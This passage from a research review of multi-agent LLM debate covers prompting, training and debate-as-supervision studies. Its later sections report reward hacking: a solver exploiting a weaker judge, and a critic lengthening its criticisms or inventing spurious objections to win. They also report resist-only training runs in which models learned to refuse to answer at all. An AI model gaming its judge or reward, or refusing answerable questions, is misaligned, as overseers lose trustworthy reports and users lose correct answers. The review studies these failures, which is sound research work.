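The best scores probably also overstate what the personas can do, because the researchers chose the winning combinations using the same questions they report scores on. CommonsenseQA's validation set has 1,221 questions, so the gain is three more right answers for two Qwen agents and thirteen for Qwen and Llama.

Randomness in text generation could produce differences of this size. If personas had no effect and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 45 runs would average about 1.1 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 81 about 1.2 points. The reported gains were smaller, at 0.25 and 1.06 points. Choosing the personas on one set of questions and testing them on another would show whether any of the gain is real.

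The harm from pairing two peacemakers is more believable. If the scores varied only by chance, the lowest could have come from any of the 45 combinations, but it came from pairing two peacemakers, as we would have predicted.

Adding a judge helped more than any persona. With ordinary prompts and Qwen as the judge, accuracy rose from 81.00% to 86.49% for a Qwen and Llama pair and from 83.62% to 86.65% for two Qwen agents. Some of this gain may come from the judge settling ties.

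The judge's own persona made little difference. In two of the groups, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at about 86–87% whether the judge was prompted to insist on correct answers or to please the debaters. Yao and colleagues conclude that judges are robust to such prompts. But when the debaters disagree, the judge can't please both, so an instruction to please them gives it little guidance.

### Hostile replies, same answers

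Yao and colleagues measured whether personas changed the final score. Qian looked more closely at individual replies in debates on opinion questions, comparing what agents said about a peer's message with what happened to their own answers. The debates used 50 multiple-choice questions from international surveys.

1. Each agent answers the question alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph to explain its choice.
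2. A program passes one agent's message to another, along with a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction.
3. The second agent writes a reply. In the same response, it labels how strongly it agrees with the message and restates its own choice and reasons.
4. The other agents see only the reply, so the labels can't influence the debate.

The friendly instruction tells the agent to look for common ground and readily concede points when the other side has merit. The hostile instruction tells it to stress-test every position, including its own, and to agree only if it has tried hard to refute the argument and is convinced. Neutral turns have no tone instruction.

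Some pairs used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and others used different versions of GPT-5.6. The mixed pairs used GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The table shows the results of two-agent debates.

| Two-agent debates (%) | Copies of one model | Different GPT-5.6 models | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement, friendly | 92.3 | 81.0 | 70.7 |
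| Strong agreement, neutral | 87.3 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| Strong agreement, hostile | 16.7 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| Qualified disagreement, hostile | 12.0 | 23.0 | 43.7 |
| Turns on which the agent changed its choice | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Groups of three gave similar results. The neutral results were close to the friendly ones, so these models mostly agree unless a prompt tells them to be critical. Hostile instructions mainly led copies of the same model to qualify their agreement. Models from different developers were much more likely to disagree, but only 9 of all 7,797 replies were labeled as strong disagreement.

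The labels also usually matched the text of the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rated the replies without access to the labels or the tone instructions, and gave the same rating as the agent in 82% to 92% of cases.

Agents ended the debate with the same choice they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Mixing models from different developers produced far more disagreement in the replies but no clear increase in changed choices.

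Hostility can change an argument without changing the answer. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that higher education is a fundamental human right, but labelled its own reply as strong agreement with Inkling's main point. Inkling accepted the objection and revised its reasons, and both kept their original answers.

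Agents that changed their choice had often first conceded to a peer's objection. When an agent strongly agreed with an objection, it changed its choice every time in the GPT-5.6 pairs and 55% of the time in the mixed pairs, although each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. When the agent kept disagreeing, it changed its choice at most 3.1% of the time.

In one of these concessions, the survey asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", since a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that in a survey this could look like avoiding the question. Terra accepted this and switched to "morally acceptable". The argument worked because it brought up how people would ordinarily understand the question, which Terra's reasoning had left out.

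### Committed after one answer

For the two open models, Qian could also read the probability the model assigned to each option. Given only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. This rose to 93.0% once its own answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%.

Later arguments barely changed these probabilities, but they did affect how Qwen rated the paragraph it had written to explain its view. After a peer disagreed, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The same objections seldom changed Inkling's rating.

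An instruction given after the opening answers therefore reaches an agent that is already nearly certain of its choice. Some of the jump in certainty could come from the reasoning behind the answer rather than from stubbornness, because the agents could reason before giving their opening answers, but Qian turned reasoning off to read the probabilities.

### What opinion questions leave out

We can't conclude from these debates that hostile instructions never change answers, or that the agents were right to keep theirs. The questions have no correct answers, so we can't count how often an agent corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. An agent that keeps its choice through several hostile replies may have good reasons or may be ignoring good objections, and we can't tell which from the results.

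Opinions may be harder to shift than calculations. If one agent forgets to carry a digit, another can point to the exact line, and anyone can check it. An argument about how much confidence to have in the United Nations rarely contains such an error. Developers may also have trained their models to give consistent answers on political topics.

The agents had little to disagree about. Under neutral instructions, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they read, so many of them presumably started with the same choice. The prompt also told them not to change their position merely because it asked them to report it. By contrast, the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested often changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. The prompt's wording could explain part of that difference, as could the different models and questions.

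### Dissent by assignment

An agent told to use a hostile tone can still agree if it is convinced, but a devil's advocate must disagree regardless. This changes what other agents can learn from its objections.

Suppose a sincere critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers it reads and 20% of the right ones. Its objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 3.5, even before anyone reads the argument. A model told to play devil's advocate objects to every answer, so its objection is useful only if the argument is. If its peers don't know that it was told to object, they may mistake the objection for sincere dissent and give up a right answer.

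Qian tested assigned dissent on the mixed pairs by returning to 300 points in the saved debates. At each point, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. Its peer then replied without knowing about the instruction.

| Result (%) | Original debates | Assigned opposition |
|---|---|---|
| First agent strongly agrees | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Peer strongly agrees in return | 50.0 | 6.3 |
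| Peer disagrees with qualifications | 25.7 | 76.0 |
| Peer changes its choice | 6.4 | 7.7 |

Agents told to disagree did so, and their peers argued back. But the share of peers that changed their choice rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about four cases. It is somewhat reassuring that agents didn't abandon their views whenever another agent was told to oppose them. Still, they rarely changed their choice in the original debates either, so the experiment doesn't show that they could tell a good objection from an invented one.

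On questions with right answers, a devil's advocate is more useful when the first answer is often wrong, which is why the trick questions Liang and colleagues used suited one so well. If a model is right 85% of the time, an advocate that always objects attacks nearly six right answers for every wrong one. The other agents or the judge then have to reject most of its objections. As models improve on a task, an advocate needs better judges to be useful.

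### Traders who end up with the same portfolio

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) studies debates whose results can be scored against historical stock prices. Each agent has a specialism. For example, the macro agent looks at the wider economy, while the technical agent looks for patterns in prices and trading volumes. The agents each propose a portfolio, criticise one another's proposals and revise their own. A simulation then holds the resulting portfolio through three months of past market data. Most of the agents are copies of GPT-5-mini.

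When four agents debated over five rounds, they initially proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the end, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. Even strong warnings in the prompts against converging didn't prevent this. The largest drop in disagreement came at the first revision, so the program's adjustments to the instructions in later rounds came too late. These long debates were expensive, and their financial results cover only two market scenarios.

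Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence, but some of it may have another cause. In one scenario, three setups with different combinations of models produced exactly the same portfolio, which split the money equally across the stocks. Agents in one setup couldn't read messages in another, so deference can't explain why the setups matched. The agents more likely fell back on the same default when the market looked bad.

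To detect convergence, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. If two agents put shares *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* of their money into asset *i*, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The divergence between two portfolios ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no stocks in common. If one agent splits its money 90/10 between two stocks and the other splits it 10/90, their divergence is 0.53. If they revise to 70/30 and 30/70, it falls to 0.12, less than a quarter of its original value. In the experiments, when the divergence after revision was below 80% of the original, the program made the agents revise again with an extra instruction.

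Gentle reminders to stay independent had no measurable effect. But a strict instruction that limited changes to 10% of the portfolio raised the average three-month return from 1.79% to 2.62% in debates between a macro agent and a technical agent across 35 scenarios. The Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with the risk taken to earn them, rose from 0.50 to 0.64.

Unlike an instruction to disagree, this rule lets an agent concede every point in its reply, as long as its portfolio barely changes. The rule partly freezes the agents' opening answers. On Li and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, full freezing prevented many more corrections than collapses. Freezing may do less harm in investing, where nobody can check an argument against a right answer and averaging two independent guesses reduces risk.

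The gain may not be reliable. When a third agent joined, the program stepped in during 97% of debates, but the Sharpe ratio improved by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. With two agents, an improvement as large as the one reported would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the rule had no effect, but the researchers tested three interventions, and allowing for that raises the figure to about 8%. Dividing the money equally among the stocks would have earned an average of 4.47% over the same scenarios, well above what the debates earned with or without the rule.

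### Asking for reasons to match

Some instructions cover how an agent should handle criticism but not whether it should agree. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had a separate model check whether each revision followed from the agent's stated reasoning. If the agent had given in without a reason or ignored a criticism, it had to revise again. Average returns didn't improve, but the portfolios became slightly less volatile, at least partly because the agents held more cash.

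A check like this addresses a real problem. In 10 of 17 debates that combined GPT-5-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main failure was that an agent reasoned coherently and then chose a portfolio that didn't fit its reasoning. In the other 7, the agents ignored criticism or stopped revising. A prompt that only improves what agents write to one another wouldn't fix the mismatch between reasoning and portfolio.

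In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang found a similar gap in debates on medical questions, where agents seemed to agree more while their reasoning became less consistent. Wang's remedy is a prompt that makes each agent commit to named medical facts and take an explicit stance on the other agents' claims, so that any disagreement has to be about something specific. In tests with two models on two sets of questions, the prompt improved the alignment of the agents' reasoning by 1.43 to 1.99 standard deviations, a very large effect. Better alignment doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because agents can all rely on the same mistaken fact.

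### Rewriting the question

Agents may also disagree, or settle on a wrong answer, because the question is unclear. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, examined debates that had ended with a wrong answer or no consensus. They traced 50% of the problems to agents misunderstanding the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to differences in formatting. Telling agents to challenge each other more wouldn't fix any of these problems.

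Their system, ConsensAgent, begins as an ordinary debate in which agents share their answers, explanations and confidence. A program watches for three warning signs:

- Most of the agents repeat their answers without reaching a consensus.
- Most of the agents swap answers with one another.
- Agents adopt a peer's answer along with an explanation that is nearly the same as the peer's.

When a debate shows signs of copying, swapping, or stalling, another model rewrites the question and the agents continue with the new version. Signs of copying or swapping appeared in 15% to 40% of cases, though some of the copying may have been reasonable, and signs of stalling appeared in 3% to 7%.

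If the agents still disagree after five rounds, a formula picks the answer. For an answer that *n* agents support with average confidence *c*, the score is

*c* × log(1 + *n*) × (1 + *S*)

where *S* is a bonus for answers that agents have held consistently. Two agents with a confidence of 0.6 score 0.66 before the bonus, and one agent with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.62. A bonus of 10% for the lone agent, with none for the other two, would lift its score to 0.69. An agent that holds out can therefore beat a majority that only recently formed, whether or not its answer is right.

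Most of the improvement came from rewriting. The table compares the full system with a version without rewriting, both using Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o. It also shows GPT-4o's best result without debate. Each test used 100 questions.

| Task (% correct) | GPT-4o alone | Debate without rewriting | Debate with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items that meet several conditions | 63 | 63 | 80 |
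| Family relationships | 50 | 42 | 62 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 64 | 54 | 60 |
| Moral judgements | 71 | 70 | 78 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 94 | 88 | 96 |
| Trivia | 59 | 43 | 77 |

Rewriting raised accuracy on all six tasks, by 6 to 34 points. Pitre and colleagues report that their system outperformed every baseline, but on questions that combine several facts, GPT-4o alone did better when it refined its own answers and took a majority vote.

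To train the rewriting model, the researchers gave GPT-4o 150 practice questions per task, along with the agents' explanations and the correct answers. GPT-4o listed three problems with each question's wording and wrote three new versions, with instructions to ensure that they led to the correct answer. The researchers tested these versions on several models and trained the rewriter on the 100 best examples. On new questions, the rewriter receives neither the correct answer nor the debate, so it can't respond to the disagreement that triggered the rewrite.

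Its rewrites may still supply part of the agents' reasoning. In the paper's example, the agents judge whether it was ethical for someone to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewrite includes an instruction to consider the damage to the machine and the responsibility that comes with using shared or expensive appliances. All the agents then give the expected answer, "unethical".

A single model might do as well as the debating groups if it received the same heavily guided question. The main comparison doesn't test this, because only the groups received the rewritten questions. When Pitre and colleagues told a model to make the prompt more specific and less ambiguous, without training it on correct answers, the results were 10% to 20% worse than with the trained rewriter. Their measure of sycophancy fell by 7% to 30% after rewriting, but the debates were usually shorter too, which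 gave the agents fewer chances to copy one another.

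## Can models be trained to disagree well?

Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself. Preference training seems to have made some chat models too agreeable, so training with a different reward might teach a model to recognize when an objection is good enough to justify changing its answer.

### What the reward has to tell apart

When an agent and its peer disagree and one of them is right, the agent can keep its answer or adopt the peer's. The table shows how many points it would earn under three possible rewards.

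| What the agent does | Reward for resisting | Reward for agreeing | Reward for ending up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps a right answer for a wrong one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps a wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps a wrong answer for a right one | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can earn full marks for resisting by never changing its answer, or for agreeing by always copying its peer, without reading the peer's argument. To earn full marks for ending up with the right answer, it has to work out which answer is better.

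Even then, an agent can score well without judging the answers. If it is right in 80% of the disagreements it trains on, never changing its answer earns 80% of the points. If it is right in half of them, always keeping its answer and always copying the other agent's both earn 50%, and it can only do better by judging the answers. The mix of training examples therefore matters as well as the reward.

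A reward for reaching the correct answer also doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. An agent that switches to the correct answer because its peer sounds confident gets the same reward as one that finds the flaw in its own working. This kind of reward requires questions with known answers, which is why most of this research uses trivia and mathematics.

### Dialogues that branch

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their method, persuasion-balanced training, around both halves of the problem. It works as follows.

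1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answer a trivia question independently.
2. They take turns persuading and responding. The persuader writes several replies, which variously use logic, appeal to emotion or claim expertise. The responder writes one reply under an instruction never to change its answer and another under an instruction to agree when possible.
3. Each reply starts its own branch, so one question produces a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the agents agree or after four turns.
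4. A program scores every reply by the right answers it contains or leads to.
5. When two replies to the same message support different answers, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred reply and the other the rejected one.
6. Pairs that favour resisting are more common, so the researchers discard some of them to balance the data.
7. The model first learns to imitate the preferred replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

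The score of a reply *y* is

*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′)

where correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the replies that directly follow it. An agent that just says "I disagree" scores nothing for that reply, but it scores 2 if two right answers follow. If it accepts a wrong answer and the branch ends, it scores 0.

Taken literally, the formula favours long arguments. An agent that accepts a correction immediately ends the branch with one point, while one that holds out can collect a point for every right answer its peer later gives. This may be one reason pairs that favoured resisting were more common.

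The procedure is still preference training, but the preferences come from an answer key rather than people's opinions of the replies.

### Training only one half

The researchers tested the method on new trivia dialogues. In half, the agent had a right answer and its peer argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the agent was wrong and the peer was right. They also trained versions of each model only to resist or only to accept.

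| Model and training | Keeps a right answer (%) | Accepts a right answer (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
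| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training the smaller Llama only to resist persuasion doubled the share of right answers it kept, but it accepted only a third as many corrections as before. On average, the same training didn't make the larger Llama better at keeping right answers. In some training runs, resist-only models learned to refuse to answer at all.

Balanced training made both Llama models better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections. With Mistral 7B, the share of right answers it kept rose from 25% to 53%, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 66% to 59%.

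The larger Llama also stopped giving way to empty objections. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, its accuracy was 73.2% before the reply and 73.4% after it. However, training reduced the smaller Llama's accuracy before any challenge, from 61.6% to 54.7%.

In another test, an adversary argued for false answers over several rounds. Balanced training cut the larger Llama's rate of adopting them from 61% to 23%, but cut Mistral's only from 44% to 42%.

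The researchers then examined what made the trained 8B model switch answers. They could predict its decision 96% of the time, and only two of their six measurements mattered: the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The confidence of the wording made no significant difference. This is an improvement on deferring to whoever sounds sure, but it will fail when the model assigns a higher probability to a misconception than to the truth. None of the six measured the quality of the argument, so we can't tell how much the reasoning mattered.

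The trained models didn't necessarily argue better either. In 11 of 20 conversations between a trained 70B model and an ordinary 8B one, the trained model relied on some form of repetition. Both models often used phrases such as "I am 100% confident".

### A strong teammate and a weak one

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with an ordinary 8B model. Without extra training, the result depended on which model answered first. Both models gave their opening answers independently, but the one that went first was also the first to respond to its partner, and so the first to face pressure to change its answer.

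Before balanced training, discussion erased 82% of the larger model's lead over the smaller one when the larger model went first. After training, it lost only 18% of that lead, or 2.1 points. The team's average accuracy over both speaking orders rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. When the trained model went first, it was still less accurate after the discussion than it was alone.

Discussion was more useful on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning, which the training hadn't covered. The larger model scored between 73% and 75% before discussion.

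| Final team accuracy (%) | 8B model first | 70B model first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 70B model | 78.5 | 73.2 |
| 70B model after balanced training | 77.7 | 78.5 |

Training therefore prevented the bad result, but an engineer who knew to let the smaller model go first would have done about as well without training.

### Practising on conflicting solutions

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and makes those that earn high rewards more likely. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on Choi and colleagues' model of debate, where an agent adds weight to each answer its peers give and its expected belief in the right answer doesn't change. It adds a step where the agent also assesses the solutions itself and adds further weight based on that assessment.

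Let *p* be the agent's belief in the right answer and *S* its total weight before the round. Its own assessment adds a total weight of *m*, and its peers' answers add *n*. If the assessment is expected to give the right answer a weight of *b*, the expected new belief is

*p*′ = *p* + (*b* − *mp*) / (*S* + *m* + *n*)

Suppose an agent has weights of 6 and 4 for the right and wrong answers, reads three answers, and adds 2 units of its own. If it splits those 2 units 60/40, as before, its expected belief stays at 0.6. If it gives 1.6 of them to the right answer, its expected belief rises to 0.627. The same advantage in the next round would add only 0.02, because the total weight has grown. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes a vote less useful. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve early and then stall or decline.

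The theory assumes that an agent can recognise better solutions, but doesn't show that training will give it this ability. To train this ability, the researchers had a model write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the problems it solved only some of the time. They then put two of the solutions into a new prompt and asked for a final answer. In one version, the two solutions gave the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order so that the model couldn't learn to favour the first. Right answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1 on both the first and second attempts.

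Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on pairs of solutions consistently improved debates among five copies of a model, compared with similar training on single solutions. It also made the models more accurate when working alone. But the model reads both solutions as an outside observer, so it mainly practises choosing between answers rather than defending its own under pressure.

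*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) isolates the effect of showing models their peers' answers during training. Including these answers raised individual agents' final-round accuracy in seven of eight cases and the accuracy of the final majority vote in six. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the vote's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. First-round accuracy improved less, and in only five cases, so the training seems to have mainly helped agents use each other's answers.

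Training can also reward the appearance of deliberation. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), a model earns reward for answering correctly, following the required format and debating the question with itself from several perspectives. It could earn the reward for debating even if the internal debate has no effect on its answer.

### Learning from the group's answer

Without an answer key, researchers can reward a model for matching the answer that a debate settles on. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, had a group of agents debate each question and then trained one model on the result. The model wrote eight answers to the question, and training reinforced the ones that scored above their average. The reward was

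2 × (matches the group's answer) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

where length is measured in tokens. A correctly formatted answer of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the group's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't. When the group is wrong, training therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The method can still work, as long as the group is right more often than the model is alone.

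The table shows results on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of a grade-school mathematics test.

| Model (% correct) | Alone before training | Three-agent debate | Alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.0 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

Across six models, training raised accuracy by an average of 8.9 points. The trained models gave only one answer per question but still beat the three-agent debates by 2.4 points on average. Results on the original, easier test were less consistent, and Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. A second round of debate and training brought little improvement and sometimes made models worse.

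It is unclear how much of this gain required a debate, since the main comparisons don't include a model trained on a simple majority vote. One experiment suggests that the easy questions, on which the agents agreed immediately, also helped. Training Qwen2.5 3B on the full set of questions gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 62.7% when it was trained only on questions that had led to at least one round of criticism. The full set was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

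Srivastava and colleagues also report that sycophancy fell from 0.28 to 0.13 on GSM-Plus, but this was due to a new debate prompt, not the training. The prompt made agents criticise their own reasoning and that of two peers, and required at least one new reasoning step before they changed an answer. The trained model answered alone, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether it had become a better debater.

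### Rewarding stability and agreement

*The Value of Variance* had found that agents changed their answers more and disagreed more in debates that ended with a wrong answer. Its training method tries to prevent those warning signs. Each agent's reward is

*α r*(stability) + *β r*(agreement) + *γ r*(confidence) + *λ r*(correct majority)

Stability is high when agents keep their answers, and agreement is high when they give the same answer as one another throughout the debate. Confidence describes the final vote and is highest when that vote is unanimous and wouldn't change if one agent left. The last term is 1 if the final majority is right and 0 otherwise.

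Three of these four terms don't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose two of five agents start with the right answer, the other three share a wrong one, and the debate lasts five rounds. The rewards below assume that all four terms have equal weight and that any agent that changes its answer does so in the first round.

| What happens | Stability, agreement and confidence | Correct majority | Total |
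|---|---|---|---|
| The two right agents persuade the others | 2.75 | 1 | 3.75 |
| The two right agents give in | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Nobody changes their answer | 1.74 at most | 0 | 1.74 at most |

The two agents with the right answer earn the most by persuading the others. If they can't, they earn more by giving in than by holding out, since the majority will be wrong either way. The method also gives agents with a record of instability more reward for being stable and less for a correct majority.

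The reported gains are nevertheless the largest of any method here. With five different models, accuracy rose from 68.4% in ordinary debate to 92.3% on grade-school mathematics, and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA. Two other multi-agent training methods reached 73.6% and 75.8% on the mathematics test, but the researchers adapted the one that scored 73.6% to optimise for consensus, so it may not have had the same reward for right answers.

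The baseline was also surprisingly weak. Five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% in ordinary debate on this test, whereas Srivastava and colleagues measured 90.7% for a single copy of the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The settings may differ, but much of the improvement could come from recovering accuracy that the debate had lost. *The Value of Variance* doesn't compare its trained groups with a single model or a vote on independent answers.

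Removing any one of the three terms for stability, agreement and confidence lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by 4 to 8 points, which is evidence that each one helped. Training the agents only on correct majorities would show how much the rewards for calm debates add overall, but that experiment is missing.

### Winning is not the same as being right

In the methods above, the reward depends on an answer key or on what the agents conclude. Debate as a form of supervision instead rewards an agent for convincing a judge. If the judge puts 80% probability on a wrong answer, the agent defending that answer gets a reward of 0.8, but it would get zero if the reward were for being right. An agent with an assigned side also has no reason to concede, so this training can't teach it to accept a correction. The hope is that the judge will pick the right answer more often when both sides argue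 as well as they can.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. One copy of a Llama 3 8B model defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech, read its opponent's, and then gave a second speech. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human judgements, partly because the original agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time.

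The debaters first learned from existing transcripts and then from debates against themselves. At each of its turns, a debater wrote two alternative speeches. The program continued the debate from both and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's side. It converted the two results, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

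If one speech led to a confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target probability of preferring the first is about 80%. DPO normally uses only which option won, but this version also uses the size of the difference.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never rewarded accuracy. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, training made the adviser more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

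The trained debaters seem to have improved by presenting more evidence. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training, while the trained advisers tended to quote less. In the advisers' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. The debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge also had a 0.98 correlation with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the advisers, so the debaters' methods weren't specific to the original judge.

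On these questions, the judge benefited from seeing evidence for both sides, but there is little sign that it benefited from the debaters challenging each other. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% with double consultancy, where it read arguments for both answers but neither adviser saw the other's. The judge was as accurate in debates with one speech per side as in those with two.

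### Critics that exploit the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a larger Google model on mathematics problems without using the answer key. The model learns to act as both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which argues against it. A weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

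The main danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and its reward rises while its work gets worse. A solver trained without a critic quickly began to do this. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

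Accuracy also held up better after the peak, which matters more than those two points because nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key. But the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate with the critic and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early experiments, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

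The problem arises because the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, which gives it the same incentive as a devil's advocate. Kenton and colleagues also tried using the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge. That critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge's decisions were noisy and hard to change.

### Unfamiliar partners and equal budgets

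A model trained to debate copies of itself may learn only to recognise its own mistakes. To be useful more widely, it has to work with models it wasn't trained with, on tasks it wasn't trained on, and do better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

| Method | Unfamiliar partners | New tasks | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | No: the untrained partner, Llama 3.1 8B, had also helped generate the training dialogues | Yes: commonsense questions and false claims | No |
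| Liu and colleagues | No: copies of the same model | Only new sets of mathematics problems | No: a vote on the opening answers, which costs less |
| Srivastava and colleagues | No: the trained model answered alone | Yes: science and commonsense questions | No |
| *The Value of Variance* | Partly: up to three of five agents inserted subtle errors | No | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No, but they tried an unfamiliar judge | No | No |
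| Kenton and colleagues | No: one model played both roles | No: only new problems of the same kind | No |

The test with sabotaged agents comes closest to showing how trained agents handle a difficult, unfamiliar partner. With one sabotaged agent among five, groups trained by the method in *The Value of Variance* scored 79.6% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 54.9% for ordinary debate. With three, they scored 56.2%, compared with 9.4%. But an agent that introduces errors mainly tests whether the trained agents can resist them. Testing with a strong but unfamiliar partner would also show whether they can accept a correction.

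Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison between debate and voting. Their debates use five agents and one round of revision, which produces ten answers, but the vote uses only the five initial answers. A vote with the same amount of compute would use at least ten answers, and more if we count the compute needed to read the other agents' solutions.

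## What happens when the models know different things?

In almost every experiment so far, all the agents read the same question and had the same facts. Each agent could in principle have found the answer alone, which is one reason a simple vote is hard to beat. If each agent holds facts that the others lack, a vote on the opening answers may be useless, because no agent can find the right answer without facts from the others.

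Researchers use the term "information asymmetry" for three situations that are easy to confuse:

- The debaters hold different facts. For example, one agent has read a patient's blood test and another has read the scan.
- The debaters have facts that the judge lacks. Arnesen and colleagues' debates about short stories worked this way.
- The debaters have the same facts but give different answers.

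Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem mainly describes agents that differ only in their answers. Whether a judge who lacks the debaters' facts can tell whom to believe is a separate question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate has often made no difference when the judge can see everything the debaters can. When the debaters hold different facts, they have to share them, and they can fail to do so without giving in to anybody.

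### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, X and Y. One agent sees only X and the other sees only Y, and both have to say how likely it is that the coins match. The first agent sees heads. The coins match only if Y is also heads, so the agent says 50%. The second agent reasons the same way about X and also says 50%.

The agents' combined information is enough to determine with certainty whether the coins match. But they agree on "50%" from the start, and they could repeat it for a hundred rounds without learning anything.

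*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses two random bits in the same way to show that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Neither agent is being sycophantic, since 50% is the right estimate given what each one knows. Telling them to push back wouldn't help, because they have nothing to disagree about. They only need to tell each other which side of the coin they saw.

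### What the agreement theorems promise

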